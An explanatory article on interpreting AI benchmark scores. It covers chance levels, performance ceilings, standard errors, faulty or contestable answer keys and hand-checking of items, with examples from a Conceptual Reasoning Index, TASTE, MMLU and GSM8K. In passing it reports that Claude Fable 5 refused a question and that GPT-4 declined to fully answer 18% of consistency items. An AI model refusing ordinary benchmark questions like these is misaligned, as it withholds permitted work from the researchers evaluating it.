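# Chance levels and performance ceilings in AI benchmarks with hand-checked questions

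## What a benchmark score does and does not say

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to several models to compare them. Each model usually gets a single score. To interpret that score, readers need to know what a model would score by guessing and what a perfect answerer would score on the same questions, some of which may be faulty or open to dispute.

In August 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.1. A reader can't tell from this alone whether 73.6 is a good score. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) set 0 at random guessing and 100 at the highest possible score. They estimate that even a model with maximally good answers would score only about 91, because the human ratings behind part of the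 index are noisy. Opus 5's score, the highest of the models they tested, is therefore far above guessing and about 17 points below the estimated limit.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Four of the index's six authors work at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and two work at Anthropic. They use "conceptual reasoning" to mean reasoning about questions where there is little evidence and no practical way to verify the answer, so people must rely on argument. They hope AI systems will help people understand and reduce the risks from AI, and they think much of that work is conceptual reasoning.

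The index combines three benchmarks. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) compares a model's ratings of arguments against short position texts with those of human experts. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's probabilities and preference orderings are logically consistent, for example whether it gives "A and B" a probability no higher than A alone. DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) contains multiple-choice questions about situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour, or in which the model deals with near copies of itself.

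LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the other two benchmarks for 20% each. A ten-point gain on LMCA therefore raises the index by six points, while the same gain on DTBench raises it by two. Cooper and colleagues chose these weights and say they may change them, add new benchmarks and retire old ones, so a score from August 2026 may not be comparable with one from a later version.

The three parts also use different kinds of measurement. DTBench gives the percentage of right answers, and random guessing already scores 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. LMCA's score, Epoch AI says, is 100 times the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 when there is no such relation. ACCoRD measures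 consistency, with 100 as a perfect score, and has no list of right answers. The scores therefore need some conversion before zero can stand for guessing on all three.

A score also depends on how the testers ran the model. Cooper and colleagues used the maximum token limits and effort levels, which let each model write out as much reasoning as it could. When another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, refused to answer a question, they used Opus 5's answer instead. The published score for Fable 5 is therefore based partly on Opus 5's answers, though it is still lower than the score for Opus 5.

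### A quiz with two mistakes in it

Suppose a teacher writes a general-knowledge quiz of ten multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each question is an *item*, a question or task that gets its own mark. The teacher's list of correct options is the *answer key*, and *accuracy* is the share of items on which a response matches the key. Accuracy therefore measures correctness only as far as the key is correct.

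This answer key has two errors. Item 4 asks for the capital of Australia, and the teacher has marked Sydney as correct instead of Canberra. Item 9 asks how many days February 2100 will have, and the key gives 29 instead of 28, since a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Both are *faulty items* because their answers in the key are wrong. An item can also be faulty because the question leaves out a condition that the answer depends on, or because an automatic grader rejects a correct answer for its format.

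The *chance level* is the expected score of a stated random guessing procedure. Someone who picks one of the four options at random on every item will, on average, match the key on 2.5 items out of ten, or 25%. The two errors don't change this, because a random pick is as likely to land on Sydney as on Canberra.

A pupil who knows everything answers Canberra and 28, loses both marks because of the errors, and finishes with 80%. This is the quiz's *ceiling*, the expected score of an ideal answerer on the benchmark as it stands, including its faults and noise. The maximum is still 100%, and a pupil who knows the other eight answers, believes that Sydney is the capital and doesn't know the century rule would reach it.

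So a mark of 70% on this quiz is 10 points short of the best that knowledge can earn, although it looks like 30.

Suppose the teacher also gives the quiz to five colleagues, who average 62%. That figure is a *human baseline*, the measured score of a stated group of people under stated conditions. It would have been different with other colleagues, more time, or permission to look things up, and a better-informed answerer could exceed it. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people without specialist knowledge. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that this beat every model tested, including the leading one, Claude Fable, at 81.9%, but has since struck out that claim. Cooper and colleagues estimated the 91 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index from how well experts agree with one another. It is not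 a human baseline, because no group of people sat the whole index to produce it.

If three models all score 80% on the quiz, the quiz cannot rank them. This is *saturation*, which occurs when top scores are so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates models. A reader who mistook 100% for the ceiling would think that all three models still had a fifth of the material to learn, and might wrongly expect their scores to rise much further.

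Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It described both benchmarks as saturated.

DTBench, which makes up a fifth of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, has little room left to distinguish the strongest models, because Fable 5 answers 98% of its questions correctly. The best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD, which are also part of the index, are well below those benchmarks' estimated ceilings. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues extend that trend to loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027, but they are very uncertain about ACCoRD.

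### How much of a score is luck

A pupil who takes the teacher's quiz might have done better or worse on ten other questions of the same difficulty. The *standard error* is the typical size of this random error, which comes from having a limited number of items. When each item is simply right or wrong, the formula is short. Let *p* be the chance of a right answer and *n* the number of items. One item contributes 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a quantity is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

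SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Nobody knows the true *p*, so in practice the observed accuracy takes its place. For Fable 5 on DTBench, *p* is 0.98 and *n* is 407, so the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 407) ≈ 0.0069, or 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives 98% plus or minus 1.4 points. On the ten-question quiz, a score of 70% has a standard error of 14.5 points, so the quiz hardly distinguishes a good pupil from an average one.

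Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The formula is also unreliable at the extremes. If a model answers ten out of ten items correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although ten right answers don't prove that the model could never miss. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. When several items share one text, a model that misreads the text may get them all wrong, so the true error is larger than the calculated one.

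LMCA scores are correlations, so this formula does not apply to them or to the index as a whole. The published interval can still be read in the same way. If plus or minus 2.1 is the usual 1.96 standard errors, the standard error of the Opus 5 score is about 1.1 points, and the 17.4-point gap to the estimated ceiling is about sixteen times as large. Bad luck with the questions cannot account for that gap. The interval does not cover errors in the figure of 91, which is itself an uncertain estimate.

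The standard error also does not account for faulty questions. Adding questions reduces the role of luck in a score but does not raise the ceiling set by errors in the answer key. If the teacher wrote ten thousand questions and got the key wrong on a fifth of them, a pupil who knew every answer would still score about 80%, with a standard error of only 0.4 points.

### Wrong keys and open questions

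The two faulty items in the teacher's quiz have right answers that anyone can look up in an atlas or a calendar. Once the teacher corrects the key, the ceiling rises to 100%. Now suppose the teacher adds an eleventh item, "Is utilitarianism the best moral theory?", and puts "no" in the key. Many moral philosophers would lose the mark, and changing the key to "yes" would not fix this, because others would then lose it. This is a *contestable item*, one on which competent experts disagree after careful thought. It may have no agreed answer to put in the key, and it is hard to say what an ideal answerer would score on it.

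The Conceptual Reasoning Index covers subjects full of questions with no agreed answer, and each of its three parts avoids scoring them in a different way. DTBench includes 130 further questions about a model's attitudes in decision theory but leaves them out of the score because, as Epoch AI notes, they have no objectively correct answers. One asks about Newcomb's problem, in which a chooser can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the chooser to take that box alone. Decision theorists have argued for decades over whether to take one box or both. ACCoRD does not score whether a claim is true, only how well a model's answers fit together, so a model could be consistent and still be badly mistaken.

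In LMCA, experts rate arguments rather than conclusions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier and smaller version of the dataset, uses utilitarianism as an example. One critic objects that it clashes with common intuitions about trolley cases, where people judge an act by more than its consequences. Another objects that it breaks down when utilities are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that both objections are sensible, and that the second is nearly irrelevant if the position text was only about finite cases. Experts therefore rate each argument from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, including how central the part it attacks is to the position, how much it weakens that part and how correct its claims are, and then give it an overall mark. Rating a short pair of texts takes them 5 to 15 minutes.

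On some items this produces something close to an ordinary answer key. One position text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry her.

A critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this reply overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. A different reply, that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, got 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, gave the first reply 0.9. The experts' marks were so close to each other that it is fair to count this as an error by the model.

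Other items leave more room for disagreement. A second position text praises approval voting, in which voters may back as many candidates as they like, partly because it frees them from voting strategically. A critic answers that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally, and fears that the slightly less preferred one might win, has a reason to back only the favourite. Four experts rated the strength of this reply at 0.55, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.94. Their overall marks were much closer, from 0.27 to 0.35, with an average of 0.315 that none of them had given. A model that answered 0.27 would match one expert exactly but miss the average, and no reference work could settle which answer is right.

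Disagreement alone does not show which defect an item has. Two raters may differ because one of them overlooked a possible reading of the text, so Cooper and colleagues had their raters discuss large differences to find such oversights. Any differences that remain after discussion may be real differences of judgment, which no correction to the ratings will remove. Such disagreement is the main reason why the estimated ceiling is about 85 for the LMCA part but 100 or very nearly 100 for the DTBench part, where every scored question has an answer that a second expert could check.

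## What random guessing scores and when a model has beaten it

A chance level depends on the guessing procedure as well as the test. On a four-option quiz, a pupil who knows none of the answers and picks at random scores 25% on average. If the pupil always picks option C instead, the score is the share of correct answers that are C, which might be 10% or 50%. Anyone who claims that a model "beats guessing" should therefore state which guessing procedure they mean and show that the model's lead is larger than luck would explain.

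### Counting the options

Uniform guessing means picking every option with equal probability. On an item with *k* options and one right answer, it succeeds with probability 1/*k*. When the *n* items of a benchmark have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average of these probabilities:

chance level = (1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂ + … + 1/*k*ₙ) / *n*

When items have different numbers of options, the chance score is the average of each item's probability of being guessed correctly. If half the items have two options and half have four, a random guesser will on average get half of the first group and a quarter of the second right, for a score of 37.5%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options, which is three, incorrectly gives 33.3%.

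Epoch AI puts uniform guessing on DTBench's 407 scored questions at 40%. If each question has one right answer, the questions can't all have the same number of options, because guessing would score 50% with two options and 33.3% with three. A mix of 60% two-option and 40% four-option questions would give 40%, as would 40% two-option and 60% three-option questions. Each question contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of guessing it correctly, and the standard error of a guesser's score is about 2.4 percentage points under either mix. About 95% of guessers would score between 35% and 45%, so a model that scored 44% would not have clearly beaten random guessing.

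Some tests ask for every option that applies and give the mark only for the exact set. The chance level then varies a great deal with the guesser. Take an item with five options, two of them right:

| Guesser | Probability of the exact set |
|---|---|
| Ticks one option at random | 0% |
| Picks a number from one to five, then ticks that many options at random | 2% |
| Flips a coin for each option | 3.1% |
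| Knows that two options are right and ticks two at random | 10% |

The chance score depends just as much on the marking scheme. If the grader gives separate credit for every correct tick and every correct blank, the coin-flipper averages 50% on the same item. A score of 20% would be far above chance under exact-set marking and far below it under option-by-option marking.

### Guessing a rating

LMCA uses ratings, so its chance level can't be calculated from the number of answer options. Its current score is based on a correlation, and a guesser whose ratings are unrelated to the arguments has an expected correlation of 0. This holds whether the guesser spreads ratings evenly from 0 to 1 or keeps them between 0.2 and 0.4, because correlation doesn't depend on the ratings' average or spread. If a judge gives every argument the same rating, the correlation is undefined, because the formula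 divides by the spread, which is zero.

A single set of random ratings will correlate slightly with the experts' ratings by chance. For *n* independent random ratings, the size of this correlation is typically about 1/√(*n* − 1). LMCA now contains 1,461 arguments, so if all of them count toward the score, this is 0.026, or 2.6 points. Chance could therefore easily produce a score of 3 but is very unlikely to produce a score of 10.

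For the 2025 version of the dataset, Cooper and colleagues instead used a loss, where lower is better. For each pair of critiques of the same position text, *d* is the difference between the human expert's overall ratings. A model's loss is 0 if it ranks the pair in the same order as the expert, *d* if it reverses them, and *d*/2 if it rates them equally. Cooper and colleagues averaged this loss over the pairs for each position and then over the positions. They weighted errors by *d* because a reversal matters less, and is less certain to be an error, when the expert saw little difference.

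A judge who orders critiques at random is wrong half the time, and so has an average loss of *d*/2 on pairs whose expert ratings differ by *d*. The chance level for a whole dataset is therefore half the average gap between the expert's ratings, which depends entirely on the critiques in the dataset. Cooper and colleagues' random judge had a loss of 0.173, which implies an average gap of about 0.35 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is also the loss a judge would have after getting every pair backwards.

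The best model, GPT-5, had a loss of 0.080. Two small models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano (0.173) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (0.174), did no better than the random judge. Eleven others, including Claude 3 Haiku, beat 0.173 by less than their own 95% margin of error, so the ranking gives little reason to think they could order the critiques either.

### Guessing consistently

ACCoRD scores consistency, so its chance level must be calculated separately for each rule. One rule, for example, is that P(A) must be at least P(A and B). A guesser who draws both probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 satisfies it half the time, because either number is equally likely to be larger. If the guesser answers in whole percentages, the two numbers match once in 101 times on average. Ties satisfy the rule, so the chance level rises to 50.5%. With answers in multiples of ten,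 it is 54.5%.

Other consistency rules have different chance levels. One rule is that P(A) and P(not A) should add up to 1. Two independent random guesses between 0 and 1 almost never do so exactly, but they pass about 10% of the time if the grader tolerates an error of five percentage points. Another rule is that preferences should not run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Someone who compares three things two at a time, choosing at random each time, can produce eight patterns of answers. Only two of these are circular, so random preferences pass 75% of the time.

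Cooper and colleagues use 567 constraints in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, drawn from a dataset with 18 types of constraint. The chance level for all of ACCoRD is therefore an average over constraints that may be easy or nearly impossible to satisfy by guessing. They did not specify how the ACCoRD guesser picks its answers when they announced the index.

The choice matters because a model that answers 50% to every probability question always satisfies both probability rules above, and so beats uniform guessing by a wide margin. Consistency is still useful to measure, since a model whose probabilities contradict one another can't be right about all of them. But a high score on such rules is only impressive if the answers also vary from question to question.

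Refusals also complicate the comparison with random guessing. GPT-4 refused to fully answer 18% of the ACCoRD items, and its published score is based on incomplete data. Counting refusals as failures can put a cautious model below random guessing, which always produces an answer, while dropping refused items means the model is scored only on the questions it answered.

### Guessers that are hard to beat

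Always answering 50% is one of several strategies that require no understanding but still do better than uniform guessing. Another is majority-class guessing, which means always giving the most common answer. On a yes/no test where 70% of the correct answers are "yes", flipping a coin scores 50% on average, while always saying "yes" scores 70%. A model that scores 65% on this test does better than a coin flip but worse than someone who knows only that "yes" is the more common answer.

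Ratings have an equivalent, which is to give every item the average rating. Suppose the score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the model's ratings and the human ones. The average overall rating in the 2025 LMCA data was a little over 0.3. A judge who always answers with the average has an error equal to the variance of the human ratings, *v*. For a judge who guesses evenly between 0 and 1, the expected error is

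*v* + (0.5 − 0.3)² + 1/12 ≈ *v* + 0.12

The second term arises because the guesses are too high on average, and the third is the variance of the guesses. The constant judge's squared error is about 0.12 lower, however much the human ratings vary. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than the constant judge, which doesn't read the arguments. Uniform guessing would have been a much easier baseline to beat.

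They took this more as a reason to distrust squared error than as a verdict on the models. If every human rating is 0 or 1 and a model answers with 0 or 1 and gets 80% right, its squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead, the error falls to 0.16, although the model knows nothing more about the arguments. A model also scores better if it knows the usual level of the ratings. On a second measure, based mainly on the size of the differences between human and model ratings, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was about level with GPT-4o (0.358 against 0.365, lower being better), even though it ordered critiques no better than chance and GPT-4o did somewhat better. The ranking loss removes this advantage, because a judge who rates everything equally loses *d*/2 on every pair, the same as the random judge loses on average.

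A *question-blind baseline* is the score of a method that sees the answer options but not the question. Test writers often leave clues to the answer in the options. If the longest of four options is right on half the items, someone who always picks the longest scores 50% without reading the questions. LMCA has clues of this kind. Cooper and colleagues noted in 2025 that critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while the long critiques they had written themselves, in their own recognisable style, were almost always strong. A judge could get a fair score by rewarding length and style without looking at the position text, which they suspected would not be very difficult. The direct check is to hide the position texts and run the same judge again, because any score that remains cannot come from weighing the critique against the position.

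Researchers can also gain an advantage over a guesser by trying many times. If they test twenty prompts, or twenty models, and report the best score, the fair comparison is with the best of twenty guessers. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, proposed the expected best score of several random guessers as a baseline for this situation. The calculation is short. Let *F*(*m*) be the probability that one guesser gets at most *m* items right. All of *t* independent guessers get at most *m* right with probability *F*(*m*)^*t*, so

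P(best of *t* guessers gets more than *m* right) = 1 − *F*(*m*)^*t*

For a test with 92 two-option items the results are as follows.

| Number of guessers | Expected best score | Probability that the best gets at least 55 right (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 5 | 56% | 18% |
| 19 | 60% | 52% |
| 76 | 62.5% | 95% |

The best guesser's advantage shrinks as the test gets longer, because guessers' scores on a long test all lie close to 50%. With 9,200 items, the best of nineteen guessers would score only about 51% on average.

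### Nineteen models on 92 pairs

These figures fit *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The correct answer for each of the 92 pairs comes from one researcher, who scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence about both.

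The model reads the researchers' scoring instructions and gives a probability that the researcher scored the first proposal higher. Some models favour whichever proposal comes first, so Baig and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders. They also asked with and without the research question that had prompted the proposals. They averaged the four probabilities into one verdict per pair, and an average of exactly 0.5 earned half a mark. A model that judged only by position would therefore score 50%, the same as the expected score from random guessing.

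The nineteen models scored between 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 59%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest. The standard error for random guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 points, which gives a 95% band around 50% of 39.8% to 60.2%. All nineteen scores fall within that band, while the estimated human score of 77% is well above it.

Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance. It scored 60%, or 55 pairs, which is nine more than expected from guessing, a difference of 1.9 standard errors. A single guesser would do at least this well about 4% of the time, which would be weak evidence of skill if Fable 5 had been the only model tested. But it was the best of nineteen, and the best of nineteen independent guessers would reach 55 pairs about half the time. The top model would have needed 60 pairs, or 65%, to bring that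 probability below 5%.

The rest of the table looks much like a table of random guessers' scores. The nineteen scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 5.2 for random guessing. The lowest score among nineteen guessers would be about 40% on average, and the lowest model scored 41%. The order of the models between the top and bottom is not evidence that some are better than others.

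Trying more set-ups widens the range further. Baig and colleagues also ran the models without the scoring instructions, with examples of researchers' past judgments, and with both examples and instructions. Across all four set-ups and nineteen models, the highest of the 76 scores was 66%, for Kimi K3 with examples and instructions. At least one of 76 independent guessers would score that high about 8% of the time, so the result is less remarkable than it looks. Baig and colleagues kept the version without examples as the benchmark, because models given examples often relied on crude cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

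A model can score at chance without answering at random. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals, Fable 5's probabilities changed by only about four percentage points on average. Its preferences were therefore fairly stable, but they had little detectable connection with the researchers'. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less stable, with an average change of about 24 points.

Models can apparently identify a quality that researchers value yet give it little weight in their own choices. Baig and colleagues asked five models separately which proposal in each of 92 pairs was more novel. These judgments correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51, and even 0.36 is more than three standard errors from zero with that many pairs. For most of the models, however, the novelty judgments were almost unrelated to the model's own preferences about the same pairs.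 The models instead favoured the proposals they judged important, and those importance judgments predicted the researchers' choices only weakly.

There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing, because its score rose with reasoning effort, and more effort would not improve random guesses. The score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum. It also rose from 46% to 58% in a different format, in which the model rated one proposal at a time and Baig and colleagues derived its preferences from the ratings. However, Fable 5 was the only model that clearly improved in both formats, and when many models are tested, one picked out after seeing the results may have improved by chance.

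Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different research questions when it could see those questions. That is more than three standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. If the pairs were independent, even the best of nineteen models would seldom score that high by luck.

The 92 pairs are not independent, because they use only 50 proposals and four of those appear in ten pairs each. A model that misjudges one of the four may get all ten pairs that include it wrong. In an extreme case, each of the four is either the better proposal in all its pairs or the worse one in all of them, and a guesser decides once whether each is good or bad. It then gets all ten of that proposal's pairs right or all ten wrong. If it guesses separately on each of the remaining 52 pairs, the standard error of its score is 11.6 points instead of 5.2, about what 19 independent pairs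 would give, and the 95% band runs from 27% to 73%. Real models will not be this consistent, but the true band is still wider than the simple formula gives.

Baig and colleagues also reported scores on the 52 pairs that contain none of the four proposals. Fable 5 was again the best, at 62%, but with so few pairs the standard error is 6.9 points, so this is only 1.7 standard errors above chance. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 56% overall to 40% on these pairs, which suggests that its overall score depended heavily on luck with a few proposals.

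A larger test would more reliably detect a model that beats random guessing. With 92 independent pairs, a model whose true accuracy was 60% would score above the 95% band for guessing slightly less than half the time. For it to do so four times in five, the test would need about 190 independent pairs, or more if the pairs shared proposals as they do now.

### Scores below chance

Luck is enough to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% on the full benchmark, since one of the models had to score lowest. But on a two-option test, a score reliably below 50% is evidence of knowledge, because a model that is wrong 80% of the time would be right 80% of the time if one reversed all its answers. This doesn't work with four options, where knowing that one option is wrong raises a guesser's chances only from 25% to 33.3%.

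A faulty answer key may explain a below-chance score. If the two labels were swapped throughout a benchmark, a model that should score 80% would score 20%, and every other competent answerer would also fall below chance. A fully reversed key is therefore easy to detect by having people answer the questions. On TASTE, other researchers agree with the key far more often than not, so its labels are not reversed.

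A model may also score below chance because it consistently prefers the wrong thing. TASTE has a clear example in the 18 pairs whose two proposals answer the same research question. When the models could see the question, sixteen of the nineteen scored below 50% on these pairs, and the average was 33%. Four models, including Claude Opus 5, got only 4 of the 18 right. A guesser would get 4 or fewer right 1.5% of the time. The low scores are not independent, since all the models saw the same 18 pairs, and by themselves they would leave some doubt that the preference is real.

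Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to judge each proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question. But Fable 5 classified 42% of the models' written justifications for same-question pairs as resting mainly on fit with the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. With the question hidden, the average accuracy of five leading models was 17 percentage points higher on the 18 same-question pairs and unchanged on the other 74.

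This is better evidence than a low score alone, because hiding the question, the suspected cause, removed much of the effect. But the nineteen models improved only to about chance, averaging 47% on the same 18 pairs. Hiding the question stopped them from using a misleading cue but did not show that they had a good one.

The models may also share a wrong preference on the 52 pairs without the repeated proposals. The nineteen models averaged 44% on these pairs, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 29% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 27%. If nineteen models guessed independently at random, the lowest score would be 27% or less only about 1% of the time. Some proposals still appear in more than one of these pairs, which makes extreme scores more likely than under independent guessing, but the suspicion is still reasonable. Opus 4.6 also wrote the proposals, so it may have judged them by the same standards it used to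 write them.

Test designers sometimes create conditions in which a habit leads to wrong answers. *ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a commonsense benchmark unrelated to ACCoRD, used chains of counterfactual statements, which require reasoning from false premises. As the chains grew moderately longer, the scores of leading models fell below random chance. A model that loses track of the chain and falls back on what is normally true would score this way, because it would pick the ordinary answer, which the counterfactual has made wrong, more often than a random guesser would.

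A single low score is harder to interpret. Suppose three newer models were tested on TASTE and one scored below 50%. On 92 pairs, the lowest of three independent guessers would get 35 or fewer right (38%) about 4% of the time. A score between 38% and 50% could easily be luck, especially given the repeated proposals. A lower score would call for the same check as before, of whether the model does better on same-question pairs when the question is hidden.

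## How questions are checked by hand and what checking misses

Designers have to examine a benchmark's questions to find the faulty ones, because a model's score doesn't show which of its lost marks were due to faulty questions. Usually an expert reads each question along with its answer. This catches many faults, but the first reviewers of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath seem to have missed most of the faults in it.

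### A second expert on every question

DTBench has the simplest procedure. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the questions, and Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently validated all 407 that count towards the score, according to Cooper and colleagues. A second specialist can notice an error in the answer key, an ambiguous phrase or a missing condition, such as how reliable the predictor in the story is.

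The number of faults left after checking depends on how many there were at first and what share the checker catches. If 5% of the answers, or about 20, were wrong at first and the checker caught four out of five, about four would remain and an ideal answerer would score 99%. These rates are invented, but they show how one careful check can bring the ceiling close to 100%. Epoch AI reports that the designers believe the ceiling is that high.

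Agreement between a question's author and its checker is weaker evidence that the answer is correct when the question has few options. If both get a two-option question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer, and the error goes unnoticed. If both get a four-option question wrong and their mistakes are random, they pick the same wrong answer only a third of the time. If the answer is a twelve-digit number, two people who reach it separately are almost certainly right, unless they made the same mistake.

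The two experts on DTBench could well make the same mistake, because they work on the same team. Even if Cooper checked every question without help, he or she may have shared an assumption with Oesterheld, such as what a near copy of an agent would do. An outsider who rejected that assumption would be more likely to spot a mistake it caused.

The models' answers are a partial outside check on the answer key. Fable 5 scored 98%, so its answers differed from the key on about eight questions. If it answered every wrongly keyed question correctly, at most about eight keys are wrong. There could be more if it made the same errors as the two experts.

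### Approving part of a large pool

Models wrote close to 14,000 consistency constraints for ACCoRD, far more than Cooper and colleagues could check. After the constraints went through an automated checker, the team checked and approved 567 of them, about 4%, and only these count towards the index.

A human check is valuable because a model can easily write a constraint that doesn't hold. For example, it might pair "most digital minds will have good lives" with "most digital minds will have bad lives" and require the two probabilities to add up to 1. But there could be no digital minds, or they could be evenly split, so someone who answers 40% and 30% is consistent but would fail the test.

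Using the whole pool would reduce random error, but not by enough to make up for many such faults. If each constraint is passed or failed independently and a model passes half of them, its standard error is 2.1 points on 567 constraints and 0.4 points on 14,000. If a tenth of the unchecked constraints were invalid, a perfectly consistent model could lose up to ten points.

At five minutes each, checking 567 constraints would take about 47 hours, while checking all 14,000 would also take far longer, at almost 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. When they announced the index, Cooper and colleagues did not say why they used only the approved constraints, but the time required makes the choice understandable.

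To find difficult critiques for LMCA, Cooper and colleagues had models write a large number of them and had their best AI judges rate them all. They kept critiques on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges rated highly, and then chose among these by hand for diversity, suitability and interest. A random sample would have contained more critiques that are easy for every good model. The drawback is that a model similar to one of those judges may look worse than an equally good model of a different kind, because the designers picked questions that are hard for models like it.

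An approved subset can also be easier than the pool it came from, even if every approved item is valid. Suppose half of a pool is easy and half is hard, and checkers approve 90% of the easy items but only 45% of the hard ones, because they can't be sure about the other hard items. Two-thirds of the approved items are then easy. A model that gets 90% of easy items and 60% of hard items right would score 75% on the whole pool and 80% on the approved subset.

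The subset may also be less varied if checkers prefer subjects they know well, and it may lean towards their own opinions. A checker who thinks one philosophical claim follows from another will approve a constraint based on that link, while one who disputes the link will reject it. Models that share the checker's view then have an advantage.

Designers can test for these effects by thoroughly checking a random sample of the unchecked items and running the same models on the valid ones. Reporting how many items the checkers rejected would also help. If Cooper and colleagues looked at 600 constraints to find their 567, the rest of the pool is probably mostly sound, whereas if they looked at 5,000, most of it is probably unsound.

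### Judging separately and then discussing

When questions have no definite answer, checkers can't mark the answer key right or wrong. LMCA's raters judge each argument separately, then discuss any large differences between their ratings. A rater who discovers an oversight during the discussion can add a new rating with a note explaining why. Cooper and colleagues always keep the original rating, which let them test how well ratings from before a discussion predict those from after it.

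Raters have to judge before they discuss a question, because their agreement means little if one has seen the other's mark. Cooper and colleagues also hid the source of each critique from the raters, except in some early ratings, but they admit that a rater can often tell when a language model wrote the critique.

This procedure can expose an oversight only if at least two people rate the same argument. LMCA has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments, and Epoch AI notes that around 50 of the arguments have four to six ratings each. At least about 60% of the arguments must therefore have only one rating.

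To check her own ratings, Cooper used AI models in place of a second person and rechecked the cases where she differed most from the strongest AI raters. This is an easy way to find oversights, but it misses any mistake that she shares with the models. Any change she makes will also usually move her rating towards theirs, which raises their scores.

### Looking for faults in the models' answers

Reading every question is often too expensive. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used statistics to decide which questions experts should read first.

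They began with a table that has one row for each model, one column for each question, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. Their main assumption is that a model's total score contains all the information the answers give about its ability. This leads to the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

P(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *zⱼ*))

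Here *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *zⱼ* is the question's difficulty. Greater ability raises the chance of a right answer on every question, so models that do well on one question should also tend to do well on any other. No two questions should be negatively correlated, except by chance, and each question should correlate positively with the total score.

A wrong answer key can reverse this. In the teacher's quiz from earlier, the key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Suppose five pupils score 80%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30% overall. The top three answer Canberra and get no mark, while the other two answer Sydney and get one. The correlation between the marks on this question and the overall scores is about −0.9, which is a good reason to recheck the question.

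Truong and colleagues applied this idea to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models on each. They calculated each question's average correlation with all the other questions, using the tetrachoric correlation, which treats a right or wrong answer as a sign that a hidden continuous quantity is above or below a threshold. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark, 450 of about 10,100 in total.

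On the benchmark where this worked best, the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 questions (84%), and the rates were lower on the other eight. How impressive a rate is also depends on how common faults are in the benchmark as a whole. Truong and colleagues found that about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid, so 50 questions picked at random from a set like that would include about 15 faulty ones.

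Nearly all of those 30 faults were in the grading. One GSM8K question asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The key gives 7 dollars, which is correct, but the automatic grader rejected "$7.00". An expert who read only the question and the key would have approved the question. Someone has to read the models' answers as well to find this kind of fault.

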